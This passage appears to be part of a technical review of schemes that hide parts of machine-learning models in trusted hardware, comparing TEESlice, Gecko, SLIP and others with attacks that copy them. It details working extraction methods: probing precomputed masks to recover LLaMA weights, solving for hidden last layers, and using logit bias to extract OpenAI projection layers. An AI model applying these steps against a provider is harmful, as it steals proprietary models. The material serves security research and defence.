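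Serdab hides the first layers, as SOLID does, but the adversary still copied ResNet18 almost perfectly. An image classifier's first layers detect edges and colours, and fine-tuning may change them so little that the public model's first layers can be used in their place. Huang and colleagues did not test SOLID's language models this way.

### No setting that works everywhere

A vendor could respond by hiding more. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for what they call the sweet spot, the cheapest setting that is about as safe as hiding everything. If C is a setting of a scheme, they want the C that minimises Cost(C) subject to

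|Risk(C) − Risk(fully hidden)| < Δ,

where the risk is the success of an attack and Δ is the difference that the vendor will tolerate. They measure cost as the share of the model's arithmetic operations that run inside the TEE, where computation is about 30 times slower than on a graphics processor. For every scheme except ShadowNet, which has nothing to adjust, they tried a range of settings and repeated the attacks on each.

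To prevent copying, the vendor had to move 100% of the computation into the TEE in 35 of the 48 combinations of scheme, classifier and image collection. The other 13 followed no visible pattern. When the vendor hid AlexNet's last layers, for example, those layers had to account for 39% of the computation for two of the image collections and 100% for the other two.

Membership inference was easier to stop. On average, hiding the last layers required the smallest share of computation to be hidden, 16.5%, which fits Mo and colleagues' view that those layers reveal the most about the training data. But that share ranged from 3% to 24%, and it varied more under other schemes. Under Soter, VGG16 needed 0.1% of its computation hidden on CIFAR-100 and 33.8% on CIFAR-10.

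*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, averaged the results over 20 cases and included two deeper classifiers that the original study had covered only in an appendix. Replicas scored between 3.85 and 4.56 times the baseline, compared with 4.57 times when everything was exposed. In some cases, hiding a small part of the model was enough, or nearly enough. Hiding the largest 1% of the weights of ResNet34, one of the two deeper classifiers, left the adversary with 14.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the baseline's 12.1%. But the same scheme left it with 74.7% on CIFAR-100.

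A vendor can therefore be lucky, but it can find out only by training the model, trying many settings and attacking each one. It would have to repeat this for each new model and data set, and the result would hold only for the attacks it had tried. SOLID's distillation difficulty is meant to avoid this effort, but it did not work for every model.

### TEESlice divides the model before training

Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, starts with a public model, called the backbone, whose weights never change. The developer adds small private layers, called slices, that take the output of one backbone layer and feed into a later one. Each slice is one-eighteenth the size of the backbone layer it feeds. The developer trains only the slices on the private data and keeps only them secret.

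The developer first adds far more slices than a TEE can hold, connecting every pair of backbone layers fewer than three steps apart. Each slice's output is multiplied by a number α, which training adjusts together with the slice's weights, while a penalty discourages complexity. The developer removes the slices with the smallest α, which contribute little to the answer, then retrains the rest and repeats this as long as the model keeps at least 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model. The developer doesn't need to consider security when choosing which slices to remove, because every weight that has learned from private data is in a slice, and every slice goes into the TEE.

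The vectors that pass between the slices and the backbone still need protection, because an adversary who saw what enters and leaves a slice could work out its weights. The TEE therefore adds a random mask r to each vector h before it sends the vector to the graphics processor. A linear operation g satisfies

g(h + r) = g(h) + g(r),

so the TEE can subtract g(r) from the reply and recover g(h), while the graphics processor sees only what look like random numbers. The calculation uses whole numbers modulo a large prime, and each mask serves once. The trick fails for non-linear steps, so the TEE runs the backbone's non-linear steps as well as the slices. It also checks the returned results at intervals with Freivalds' algorithm, a quick random test of whether someone has multiplied matrices correctly.

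Each mask requires computing g(r) beforehand, which takes as much arithmetic as running the layer. Reviewers of the paper worried that a busy device would run out of masks and that the measurements left out this computation. Zhang and colleagues answered that the device could request a new batch from the vendor when fewer than 5% remained. A customer who wants to run the model without any connection to the vendor would have to let the TEE make the masks itself.

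### TEESlice's security and cost

Replicas of TEESlice models scored 1.23 times the fully hidden baseline on average, compared with 3.76 times for Soter, the best of the older schemes. Membership inference did no better than guessing. The TEE performed 4.95% of the computation on average, with a range of 0.3% to 12.5%. In Li and colleagues' 20 cases, the average replica scored 1.32 times the baseline and the TEE's share was 3.44%.

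Both papers describe this protection as equal to full hiding, but the averages are not quite equal. On CIFAR-10, the replica of ResNet18 scored 31.4% against a baseline of 19.9%, and the replica of VGG16 scored 30.9% against 14.6%. On CIFAR-100, the replicas of all three main classifiers scored below the baseline. Part of the difference may come from the replica's architecture, because the adversary copies TEESlice's ResNet18 backbone even when the fully hidden model is an AlexNet or a VGG16. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000, they found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full hiding. This makes a large hidden weakness unlikely but does not prove that the two are equal.

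The membership results are weaker evidence than they look. The attack was right exactly 50.00% of the time in all 12 cases, against both TEESlice and the fully hidden models. Half of the test images were members, so the adversary's classifier probably gave the same answer for every image. Because the attack did no better than chance on either model, it cannot show whether a more sensitive attack would find a difference between them. TEESlice's design gives a better reason to expect no extra leak, because the backbone was never trained on the private data.

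Customers lose little accuracy, with an average relative loss of 0.34% when AlexNet is excluded. AlexNet improved because the ResNet18 backbone is a better network. The largest fall that Li and colleagues report was ResNet34's on CIFAR-100, from 81.0% to 76.5%, which is more than the pruning rule is supposed to allow. An earlier design called eNNclave also used a public backbone but kept only the last layer private, and it lost 34% on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Spreading small private parts through the network appears to preserve the accuracy.

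On a desktop computer with SGX, a TEE built into some Intel processors, classifiers protected by TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 when they ran wholly inside the TEE and 103 to 495 with no protection. The slices took 40% of TEESlice's running time, moving data in and out of the TEE took 36%, the non-linear steps took 21%, and the backbone's work on the graphics processor took only 3%.

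### Slices for language models

Language models already have something close to a slice, because many developers fine-tune them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen layer. The added matrices can be up to 10,000 times smaller than the model. Li and colleagues treat them as slices, and use the total size of a slice's weights instead of α to decide which ones to remove.

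Attention is harder to divide, because it multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input. If the TEE masks both, the graphics processor computes

(q + r_q)(k + r_k) = qk + q·r_k + r_q·k + r_q·r_k.

Only the last term can be computed in advance. To recover qk, the TEE would have to compute the two middle terms itself, which takes at least as much work as computing qk directly. Li and colleagues instead replace attention, where this doesn't harm the model's performance too much, with a substitute that multiplies inputs only by fixed weights. During training, each attention block is a mixture of the original and the substitute, with a penalty on the original's share, β. Blocks that end training with a small β then use only the substitute. The new weights are used outside the TEE, so the vendor would have to train them without private data to follow the design's principle.

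The original study included a small test on BART, a language model from 2019. Replicas made under TEESlice averaged 55.5% accuracy on three classification tasks, compared with 56.1% when the model was fully hidden and 81.5% when it was fully exposed. As in the tests of SOLID, the replicas scored about as low as the test allows. On the task of judging whether a film review is positive, the replicas made under TEESlice and those made with the model fully hidden both scored exactly 50.92%, presumably by giving the same answer every time.

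### Gecko asks whether a public encoder helps the adversary

Even if the public layers contain no private data, they may make the hidden layers easier to copy. A public encoder turns a picture into a short list of useful features, and an adversary may find it easier to learn how a hidden layer uses those features than to learn the whole task from pictures. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a feature-space shortcut in *Gecko* and designed their system to avoid it.

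Gecko also protects the customer's data. The customer runs the public encoder on its own machine, encrypts the features and sends them to the vendor's server. The server applies its hidden layers with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on numbers without decrypting them, and the customer decrypts the answer. Such computation is very slow, so running the encoder outside it saves a lot of time. Gecko answers in 0.4 to 2.2 seconds, while two recent systems that encrypt an entire ResNet50 took 145 and 188 seconds.

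To weaken the shortcut, Gecko sends features from about 50 places in the public network to the server, including early layers, instead of only the final features. A fixed random projection compresses the features from each place to 2,000 numbers, or 104,000 in total for the larger encoder. The hidden part learns a weight for each of these groups and then applies a single linear layer.

Wei and colleagues' adversary knows every public component and the architecture of the hidden part. It receives class probabilities, which carry more information than the hard labels in Zhang and colleagues' threat model. It also follows the protocol, so every vector it submits comes from a real input. Wei and colleagues trained Gecko on Caltech101, a set of images in 101 classes, and attacked it with Knockoff Nets, using ImageNet images as queries. At 6,400 queries, the replicas reached the following accuracy.

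| Secret model | How the adversary builds the replica | Original's accuracy | Replica's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned classifier | starts from the public backbone and trains everything | 94.54% | 93.11% |
| Gecko | starts from the public backbone and trains everything | 95.48% | 85.71% |
| Gecko | keeps the public backbone fixed | 95.48% | 83.38% |
| Gecko | keeps the whole public encoder fixed, projection included | 95.48% | 55.81% |

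An adversary will choose whichever method works best, so the relevant figure for Gecko is 85.71%. Reusing the exact encoder did not help, and with 200 or more queries the adversary always did better by training the whole replica freely. Wei and colleagues claim only that the public components gave no consistent advantage in the attacks they tried, not that Gecko prevents copying, and they call 85.71% a substantial risk in itself.

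In the first row, the fully hidden baseline, an adversary with probabilities and several thousand queries copied a classifier almost perfectly without holding any of its private weights. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with hard labels and a few hundred queries, the same method usually got less than a quarter of the answers right on tasks with ten or more classes. A vendor's promise that a partial release is as safe as full hiding therefore guarantees much less protection in the first setting than in the second.

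Wei and colleagues also exposed part of a private CIFAR-10 model's weights. The replica's accuracy at 5,000 queries rose by about 43 percentage points, which supports Zhang and colleagues' case against training before partition. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced Gecko's features with the same quantity of features from the end of the encoder. The replicas then scored 19 to 27 points higher, although the encoder was just as public and free of private data. So a vendor who divides the model before training still has to choose carefully where the public part ends.

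Wei and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let F be the function that the complete model computes, P the public part, and H a measure of uncertainty called entropy. Under ideal conditions,

H(F | P) = H(F),

so that seeing the public part tells the adversary nothing about the function. The conditions are that the public part carries no information about the private task and that the features lose no information about the input. The proof also assumes that, when nothing is lost, the hidden part is as uncertain as the complete function, which is a large part of what a vendor would want to know. And the theorem concerns uncertainty before the first query. Wei and colleagues accept that it is not a direct measure of how hard copying is.

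Gecko's encoder is frozen, and its hidden part is linear once training ends, so Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' equation-solving attack should apply to it. With 104,000 features, about 104,001 suitably independent inputs would give enough equations to determine a working equivalent of the hidden layer, apart from small errors from the encryption. The tests stopped at 6,400 queries, which may be why the replica with the fixed encoder did so badly. An adversary who broke the protocol could simplify the task by sending vectors with a single non-zero entry, and the server could not easily notice because its inputs are encrypted.

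### When the public part is the valuable part

The design works only if publishing the public layers does the vendor no harm. Wei and colleagues state this as their public-resource assumption, which requires that the encoder be independently available and not adapted to the vendor's task. A hospital supplier that has fine-tuned a standard image network to recognise pneumonia meets the condition easily, because its secret comes from the last stage of training and can be stored in a small private addition.

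A company that trains a leading language model from scratch has no equivalent public model to use as a backbone, because most of what it wants to protect is in the pre-training. It could start from the best open-weight model and put its own improvements into slices, but the slices would have to supply everything that the open model lacks. TEESlice kept its accuracy with small slices because the public ResNet18 was already about as capable as the classifiers it replaced. The experiments give no evidence that slices using a few per cent of the computation could make up the difference between two generations of language models. Li and colleagues extend the method to language models only where LoRA supplies the private part, and Wei and colleagues leave transformers and generative models to future work.

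The condition also limits what the customer gets. In both designs, the customer could have downloaded the public layers anyway, so the vendor releases none of its own work. The customer gains speed and, under Gecko, privacy for its inputs, but gets no better layers to study or fine-tune. SOLID would give customers most of the vendor's model, which is why its supporters accept the risk of publishing privately trained layers.

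How much the objection matters depends on what the developer wants to keep secret. A backbone trained entirely on public data can be expensive to train and still reveal nothing about private records. A developer worried about membership inference could publish that backbone and hide every layer trained on confidential data. But if the developer is worried about copying, publishing the backbone would give away most of what it paid for.

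## The view that a security claim needs a proof

DarkneTZ looked safe in Mo and colleagues' tests, but not against a different attack that Zhang and colleagues tried later. An experiment can rule out only the attacks it includes. Cryptographers prefer a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind, including those that nobody has invented yet. For a partially released model, such a proof has to show that the messages between the public and hidden parts don't help the adversary work out the hidden weights.

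### Proof by simulation

The usual method is to imagine a program, called a simulator, that has only the information the adversary is allowed to have. The simulator must produce a fake record of everything the adversary would see while the protocol runs. If nobody can tell the fake record from a real one, the adversary learns nothing extra from the real messages, because it could have run the simulator instead.

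Suppose a trusted machine holds a secret digit s. It picks a random digit r and sends the last digit of s + r, so if s is 7 and r is 5, it sends 2. Whatever s is, all ten digits are equally likely to appear. A simulator that doesn't know s can therefore produce messages that look exactly like the real ones by picking random digits.

Now suppose the machine chooses r only from 0, 1 and 2. If s is 7, every message is 7, 8 or 9. A simulator without access to s cannot imitate these messages, so the proof fails, and an adversary who sees a few of them can work out s.

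Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, apply this standard to a model divided between a trusted and an untrusted machine. The adversary controls the untrusted machine. It may know the input x, the model's answer Θ(x), and Θ_D, the share of the weights on its own machine. The protocol is secure if, for every valid input, an efficient simulator exists such that

View(x) ≈ Sim(x, Θ(x), Θ_D).

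The view is everything the untrusted machine holds or receives, and ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart.

### SLIP splits each weight matrix

The proofs concern a Microsoft design that *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a year earlier. To save on cloud computing costs, a company runs most of a language model on a customer's device and keeps a small share of the weights on a trusted machine, such as its own server. The adversary has full control of the device, knows the architecture and the protocol, and can query the trusted machine freely.

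DarkneTZ and SOLID hide whole layers, but SLIP divides individual weight matrices. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors. The numbers σ are ordered from largest to smallest and measure how much each piece contributes. The trusted machine keeps the first k pieces, which sum to W_C, and the untrusted machine gets the rest, which sum to W_D. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and k is 50, multiplying a vector by W_C takes about 410,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for W_D.

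A model without its largest pieces is useless as it stands. Refael and colleagues removed pieces from Llama2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For some layer types, removing fewer than ten pieces in a single block raised perplexity from about 10 to thousands.

### Masking the activations

The two machines have to compute every split layer together. If the trusted machine sent the activations X unmodified, the adversary would see each layer's input and output. It could then collect linear equations and solve for W, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did with a private final layer.

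SLIP avoids this with a method that Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, designed for a different purpose. They wanted to hide users' inputs from a server that already knew the weights. SLIP hides the activations because they would give away the weights. TEESlice masks its vectors in the same way. For one layer, the steps are:

1. Before the query arrives, the trusted machine draws a random vector M, the mask, and computes MW_D.
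2. It sends X + M to the untrusted machine.
3. The untrusted machine returns (X + M)W_D, which equals XW_D + MW_D.
4. The trusted machine subtracts MW_D and is left with XW_D.
5. It adds XW_C, which it has computed itself, to get XW. It then applies the layer's non-linear function, and the result is the X for the next layer.

The arithmetic here is on whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so results wrap around like the last digit in the example above. Suppose the adversary sees the value y in one position of the masked vector. For every possible activation x, only the mask m = y − x modulo p would have produced y, and the trusted machine picks that mask with probability 1/p. The chance of seeing y is therefore 1/p whatever x is, so the adversary learns nothing about x from y. Each position has its own independent mask, so the same holds for the whole vector.

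The wrap-around is needed to hide s. If the machine with the secret digit had sent 12 instead of 2, the adversary would have known that s was at least 3, because r cannot exceed 9. The wrap-around requires rounding the model's numbers to integers first, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5% in Tramèr and Boneh's image classifiers.

### What the theorems cover

Jain and colleagues' first theorem concerns an adversary who follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. Their simulator replaces each masked vector with random numbers and attaches the model's real answer. By the argument above, the fake record has the same distribution as the real one. The adversary therefore learns nothing from the protocol beyond the model's answers and the weights it already holds. If the masks are truly random, this holds however much computing power the adversary has. In practice, a pseudo-random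 generator would produce the masks, and the guarantee would depend on nobody being able to break it.

An adversary who deviates from the protocol could return a wrong product. This would spoil the answer and might also reveal something about the weights, because the adversary could add a chosen error inside the model and see how the answer changes. The second protocol therefore checks every reply with Freivalds' algorithm. The trusted machine draws a secret random matrix Z with t columns and computes V = W_D Z in advance. When a reply R arrives, the machine checks that RZ = (X + M)V, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and stops without answering if they differ. A wrong reply passes with probability 1/pᵗ, so over L layers the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most L/pᵗ. Slalom uses a similar check, and Tramèr and Boneh put the chance of fooling it on a 50-layer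 network at less than 1 in 22 billion.

Both theorems apply to a plain chain of layers in which every layer is split. Jain and colleagues' theorems don't cover the protocol that Refael and colleagues describe for a transformer's attention step.

Refael and colleagues propose using SLIP to split only some layers. When the layer after a split layer is not split, the trusted machine sends the activations unmasked, because the untrusted machine needs them to continue. The simulator cannot produce these activations, so the theorems don't apply to this version. If a single split layer sat between two unsplit ones, the adversary would know its input and output and could solve for the secret share. Refael and colleagues suggest splitting whole blocks of neighbouring layers, which makes the equations much harder to solve, but the theorems still don't apply.

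### The attack on precomputed masks

Computing MW_D for every new mask is a lot of computation for a small TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, published in February 2026, timed LLaMA-3 8B on an Intel processor with SGX. Given a 128-token prompt, the model took 187 seconds to produce the first word of its answer with fresh masks, and 3.61 seconds with a common shortcut.

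For the shortcut, the TEE stores a few random vectors N₁, …, N_K and their products with the weights when it starts up. It then builds each mask from them with fresh random coefficients:

M = α₁N₁ + … + α_K N_K, so that MW = α₁(N₁W) + … + α_K(N_K W).

With K = 10, the memory needed for one layer falls from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB.

Each mask uses new coefficients but combines the same K stored vectors. Suppose the only stored vector is (3, 1) and the activations are (x₁, x₂). The adversary sees (x₁ + 3α, x₂ + α), where α is the new coefficient. Subtracting three times the second number from the first cancels α and gives the adversary x₁ − 3x₂. A simulator that sends uniformly random vectors no longer works, because the real masks in this example always lie along one line and the adversary can tell the difference. In LLaMA-3 8B, the masks span only 10 of 14,336 dimensions.

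The attack used this weakness against a design modelled on TransLinkGuard, whose secret permutation shuffles the masked activations. The adversary controls what enters the TEE. It first sends a vector of zeros slightly more than K times, so the TEE returns only shuffled masks. The adversary uses these to work out the space that the masks occupy and to build a filter that removes them. It then sends one vector for each position, with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, and the filtered replies show where the permutation moves each entry.

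This recovered the secret permutations and, with them, the weights. The rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. The table shows the effort for one layer, for a program running on a single processor thread.

| Model | Queries to the TEE | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
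| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At this rate, attacking all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. Increasing K, or randomly selecting from the stored vectors each time, slowed the attack but did not stop it.

A related attack defeated the integrity check in Soter, which mixes test vectors with known answers into the real data. Soter builds these test vectors from ten stored ones, so an adversary can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

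Both attacks ran on simulations of the protocols. Soter's published design includes stored vectors, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* argues only that TransLinkGuard would need stored masks to run large language models at a useful speed.

The same paper lists SLIP among the systems that use masks but does not attack it. SLIP's proof requires fresh masks, yet its latency estimate appears to assume that the trusted machine builds them from 50 sampled vectors. If those vectors stayed the same, an adversary could find the space the masks occupy by sending one input repeatedly. The activations would not change, so the messages would differ only in their masks. The adversary could then filter out the masks and see most of each hidden activation.

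### What the proof leaves open

The simulator receives the model's answers and the exposed weights, so the proof does not limit what an adversary can learn from them. Refael and colleagues state that SLIP does not prevent someone from copying the model using its answers alone. Both machines also see the input, so if the vendor's server is the trusted machine, the vendor can read the customer's text. Many customers wanted to run the model themselves to avoid this.

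Jain and colleagues assume that the split between exposed and hidden weights is "safe", meaning that whatever an efficient adversary can build from the exposed weights and the model's answers, another efficient adversary could build about equally well from the answers alone. This definition formalizes the comparison with the fully hidden baseline. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of weights, so the two adversaries can differ greatly in how much work they do. If the exposed weights cut the number of queries needed to steal the model from a billion to a thousand, the split could still count as safe.

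Nobody has proved that SLIP's split is safe. Refael and colleagues presented its safety as a hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning the exposed part of Phi-2 on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The model did not recover in the configurations that placed 92% to 97.5% of it on the untrusted machine, but recovery became easier as they exposed more. The simulated adversary trained only on public data, while the security definition also lets an adversary use the secret model's answers.

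The exposed share also contains more information than its poor performance suggests. Refael and colleagues show that hiding a single piece of a matrix fails. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, so an adversary who has all but one can work out the direction of the last, just as two edges of a box fix the direction of the third. For larger k, if W is square and has full rank, the exposed share determines the k-dimensional space that contains the missing u vectors, and likewise for the v vectors. Apart from the effects of rounding, only k × k numbers remain unknown. With k = 50, the trusted machine stores about 410,000 numbers for each matrix, but the adversary has to find only 2,500. An adversary who trained only those numbers might restore the model far more easily than the fine-tuning test suggests.

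The trusted machine must also be secure in practice. Tramèr and Boneh's guarantee to remote users assumes that the trusted execution environment behaves like a trusted third party, and they noted in 2018 that researchers had found side-channel attacks on Intel's SGX. Jain and colleagues leave protection against side channels and weak random numbers to whoever builds the system.

### Cost and relevance

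Researchers who rely on attack experiments can object that provable security is too slow. Refael and colleagues cite an estimate that the strongest form, cryptographic obfuscation of a whole program, takes 77 seconds to evaluate an AND function on 32 bits. Tramèr and Boneh found that one cryptographic system for neural networks was at least 200 times slower than running the network inside a TEE, and another was at least 1,000 times slower.

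Masking is much faster, but SLIP (Refael et al.) underestimates how long it would take. The paper puts the total time for a 32-token input to a model the size of Llama2-7B at 222 milliseconds, including 71 for the network. It counts the 35-millisecond network delay once, but each of the 70 split layers has to wait for its own exchange, so the delays add up to 2.45 seconds. The paper's formula also gives 18.5 million numbers to transfer, ten times the figure in its results, and sending them at the assumed 25 MB a second would add about 3 seconds.

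Computing MW_D beforehand adds to the trusted machine's work. Jain and colleagues call a protocol efficient if the trusted machine does no more than about a tenth of the work it would need to run the model alone. With a fresh mask for every layer, SLIP can meet this condition only if computing MW_D isn't counted.

A second objection is that the proof concerns the protocol, while the vendor cares about what the model can do. Wei and colleagues copied a fully hidden classifier almost perfectly from its answers, so a protocol that leaks nothing beyond those answers would not have stopped them.

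People who want a proof accept that limit. Refael and colleagues answer that cryptography reduces the problem to whether the split is safe, so experiments can concentrate on the exposed weights and don't have to test every message between the machines. The attack on precomputed masks supports their position, because it worked by breaking a condition that the proof states explicitly.

They respond to concerns about overhead by saying that the trusted machine can prepare masks while it is idle, and that delays shrink when both machines are in the same place. Slalom moved more than 50 MB per image between a TEE and a graphics processor, but was still 10.7 times faster than running the whole classifier in the TEE, not counting the time spent preparing masks. A vendor's server could also supply single-use masks, as Zhang and colleagues suggested for TEESlice. For a scheme like TransLinkGuard,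 which masks one multiplication per layer, the precomputed products for LLaMA-3 8B would total about half a megabyte per token.

The assumption that a split is safe is easiest to defend when the exposed weights come from a public model, as in TEESlice. Because TEESlice also uses single-use masks and Freivalds' check, it comes closer than SLIP to meeting the conditions set by those who require a proof.

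## What the adversary sees of the model's outputs

The security proofs for SLIP allow the adversary to learn whatever the model's answers reveal, which depends on the form of the answers. If a service returns the raw score of every possible answer, an adversary may be able to recover a hidden last layer exactly, sometimes within a thousand queries. If it returns only the top answer, exact recovery becomes much harder, but an adversary can still train a good copy.

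### Solving for a hidden last layer

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues attack a hidden linear layer that follows a frozen public encoder. They compute the layer's input, a vector called an embedding, themselves, and the service returns the layer's output scores. Each score therefore gives them a linear equation in the hidden weights.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the hidden layer computes one score with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. The adversary knows none of these three values. It sends three texts whose embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the service returns 2.5, −0.5 and 1.5. If a₁ and a₂ are the unknown weights and b is the bias, then

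a₁ + b = 2.5,
a₂ + b = −0.5,
a₁ + a₂ + b = 1.5.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives b = 0.5, so a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −1. If the embedding has n numbers, n + 1 texts are enough no matter how many scores the layer computes, because each text gives one equation for every score.

The texts' embeddings have to be independent. If the third embedding had been (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two, its score would have been halfway between theirs whatever the weights, and the adversary would have learned nothing from it. This is unlikely to happen by accident. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues prove that embeddings drawn at random from a cube are independent with probability 1.

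Earlier equation-solving attacks changed one input number at a time and observed the output. That doesn't work on text, because the adversary would have to find a sentence with a particular embedding. In this attack, the adversary only needs to know the embeddings, so it can use almost any sentences. Because computers round their results, in practice the adversary collects some extra outputs and uses least squares to find the weights that fit them all most closely. The core of the attack took 20 lines of code.

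If the service returns log-probabilities instead of logits, the adversary can still use the differences between scores. Suppose the layer computes a second score, with weights (1, 1) and bias 0. The text with embedding (1, 0) has logits 2.5 and 1.0, and its two log-probabilities also differ by 1.5. For the other two texts, the differences are −1.5 and −0.5. From these three values, the adversary can calculate that the two scores' weights differ by (1, −2) and their biases by 0.5.

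The adversary uses these values for the first score and sets the second to zero. Its replica has logits 1.5 and 0 for the first text, and softmax turns them into 81.8% and 18.2%, the same probabilities as the original model's.

### When the owner has fine-tuned the encoder

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks, using the public BERT encoder. The SST-2 task is to classify a film review as positive or negative, and the MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows their results for BERT-base, whose embeddings have 768 numbers.

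| Task | Encoder | Original's accuracy | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | frozen | 75% | 769 | 100% |
| SST-2 | fine-tuned | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
| MNLI | frozen | 43% | 1,536 | 100% |
| MNLI | fine-tuned | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |

When the encoder was frozen, the adversary needed at most twice as many queries as the embedding has dimensions to copy the model. But the models it copied this way were poor. On MNLI, the frozen model got only 43% right, compared with 33% for guessing. This low accuracy gives an owner good reason to fine-tune the encoder, and the more that training changed the encoder, the less the adversary's copy agreed with the owner's model, with agreement falling steadily.

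The usual alternative is a learning-based attack like the one in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, which fine-tunes public BERT on the service's answers. The adversary can send Wikipedia sentences or even random strings of words. With 67,349 random queries, replicas agreed with the original on 92.8% of SST-2 reviews. With 1,821 queries, equation-solving came within about 10 percentage points of this.

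That comparison favors equation-solving, because the learning-based attack doesn't need that many queries. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues gave it only 1,536 Wikipedia sentences, its replica of a fine-tuned BERT-base agreed with the original on 91.6% of reviews. With so few queries, neither attack did much better than guessing on MNLI.

They also combined the two methods in a hybrid attack:

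1. The adversary trains a replica on the service's answers, which brings its encoder closer to the owner's private version.
2. It runs the same queries through the improved encoder to get better estimates of the embeddings.
3. It solves for the last layer by least squares and puts the result in place of the last layer it had trained.

The hybrid attack needs no extra queries because it reuses the answers from the first step. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues think it helps because ordinary training penalises large weights, while least squares only minimises the fitting error.

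Tests of the hybrid attack covered six kinds of encoder and three tasks, with one query for every ten of the owner's training examples. The attack matched or beat pure learning on accuracy in 17 of the 18 cases, although the gains were small. The largest was for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on MNLI, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.3% and agreement from 65.4% to 69.4%. With only two queries for each number in the embedding, the hybrid attack did worse than pure learning in 10 of the 18 cases. In one of them, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 81.1%, probably because the trained encoder was still too far from the owner's.

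Equation-solving against a fine-tuned BERT-base worked better with real film reviews as queries than with random strings, giving 81% agreement on SST-2 compared with 63%. A provider looking for strange queries would have trouble distinguishing 1,536 ordinary reviews from normal use.

### Recovering the last layer when nothing is public

An adversary can recover a model's last layer even when the rest of the model is secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to commercial OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They targeted the projection layer, which turns a hidden vector of h numbers into a logit for each token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, this layer turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits.

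The attack works because the model computes many logits from a hidden vector with far fewer numbers. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the hidden vector has two numbers, x and y. If the layer computes the logits x, y and x + y, the third logit is always the sum of the other two. An adversary who has seen two independent sets of logits can build every later set by adding multiples of those two. The adversary can therefore conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers, even without seeing any hidden vectors.

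To estimate a model's width, h, the adversary collects the logits for slightly more than h prompts, puts them in a matrix and computes its singular values. About h of them are large, and the rest are close to zero. On LLaMA 65B, the attack's estimate was within two of the true width, 8,192.

The same calculation also gives the layer's weights, but only as a product WG, where W is the true weight matrix and G is an unknown h × h matrix. The adversary cannot fully remove this ambiguity with any set of outputs, because rotating all the hidden vectors and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every output unchanged.

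If the rest of the model were public and frozen, the adversary could solve for the projection layer directly, as in the attack on BERT. This would take about as many prompts as when the rest is private, but the result would be far more useful. LLaMA 7B's projection layer contains about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model. An adversary who already held the other 98% would then have the complete model, rather than a single layer with nothing to attach it to.

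No commercial service returned all the logits, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's service gave the five highest log-probabilities and accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer can add to the logit of a chosen token before softmax. Customers use this to encourage or block particular words. The adversary adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token R that normally comes first. If y stands for a reported log-probability and z for an original logit, then for each boosted token i

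z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

For example, if a bias of 10 gives the boosted token a reported value of −0.1 and the top token has −3.1, the boosted token's original logit is 7 below the top token's. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To find only the width h, the adversary needs logits for slightly more than h tokens, which takes far fewer queries.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
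|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and compared the two extracted layers with the real ones. The layers matched closely once Carlini and colleagues had corrected for G.

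Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have raised the count. They consider the leak useful on balance because the set of outputs a model can produce works like a signature, which customers could use to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model.

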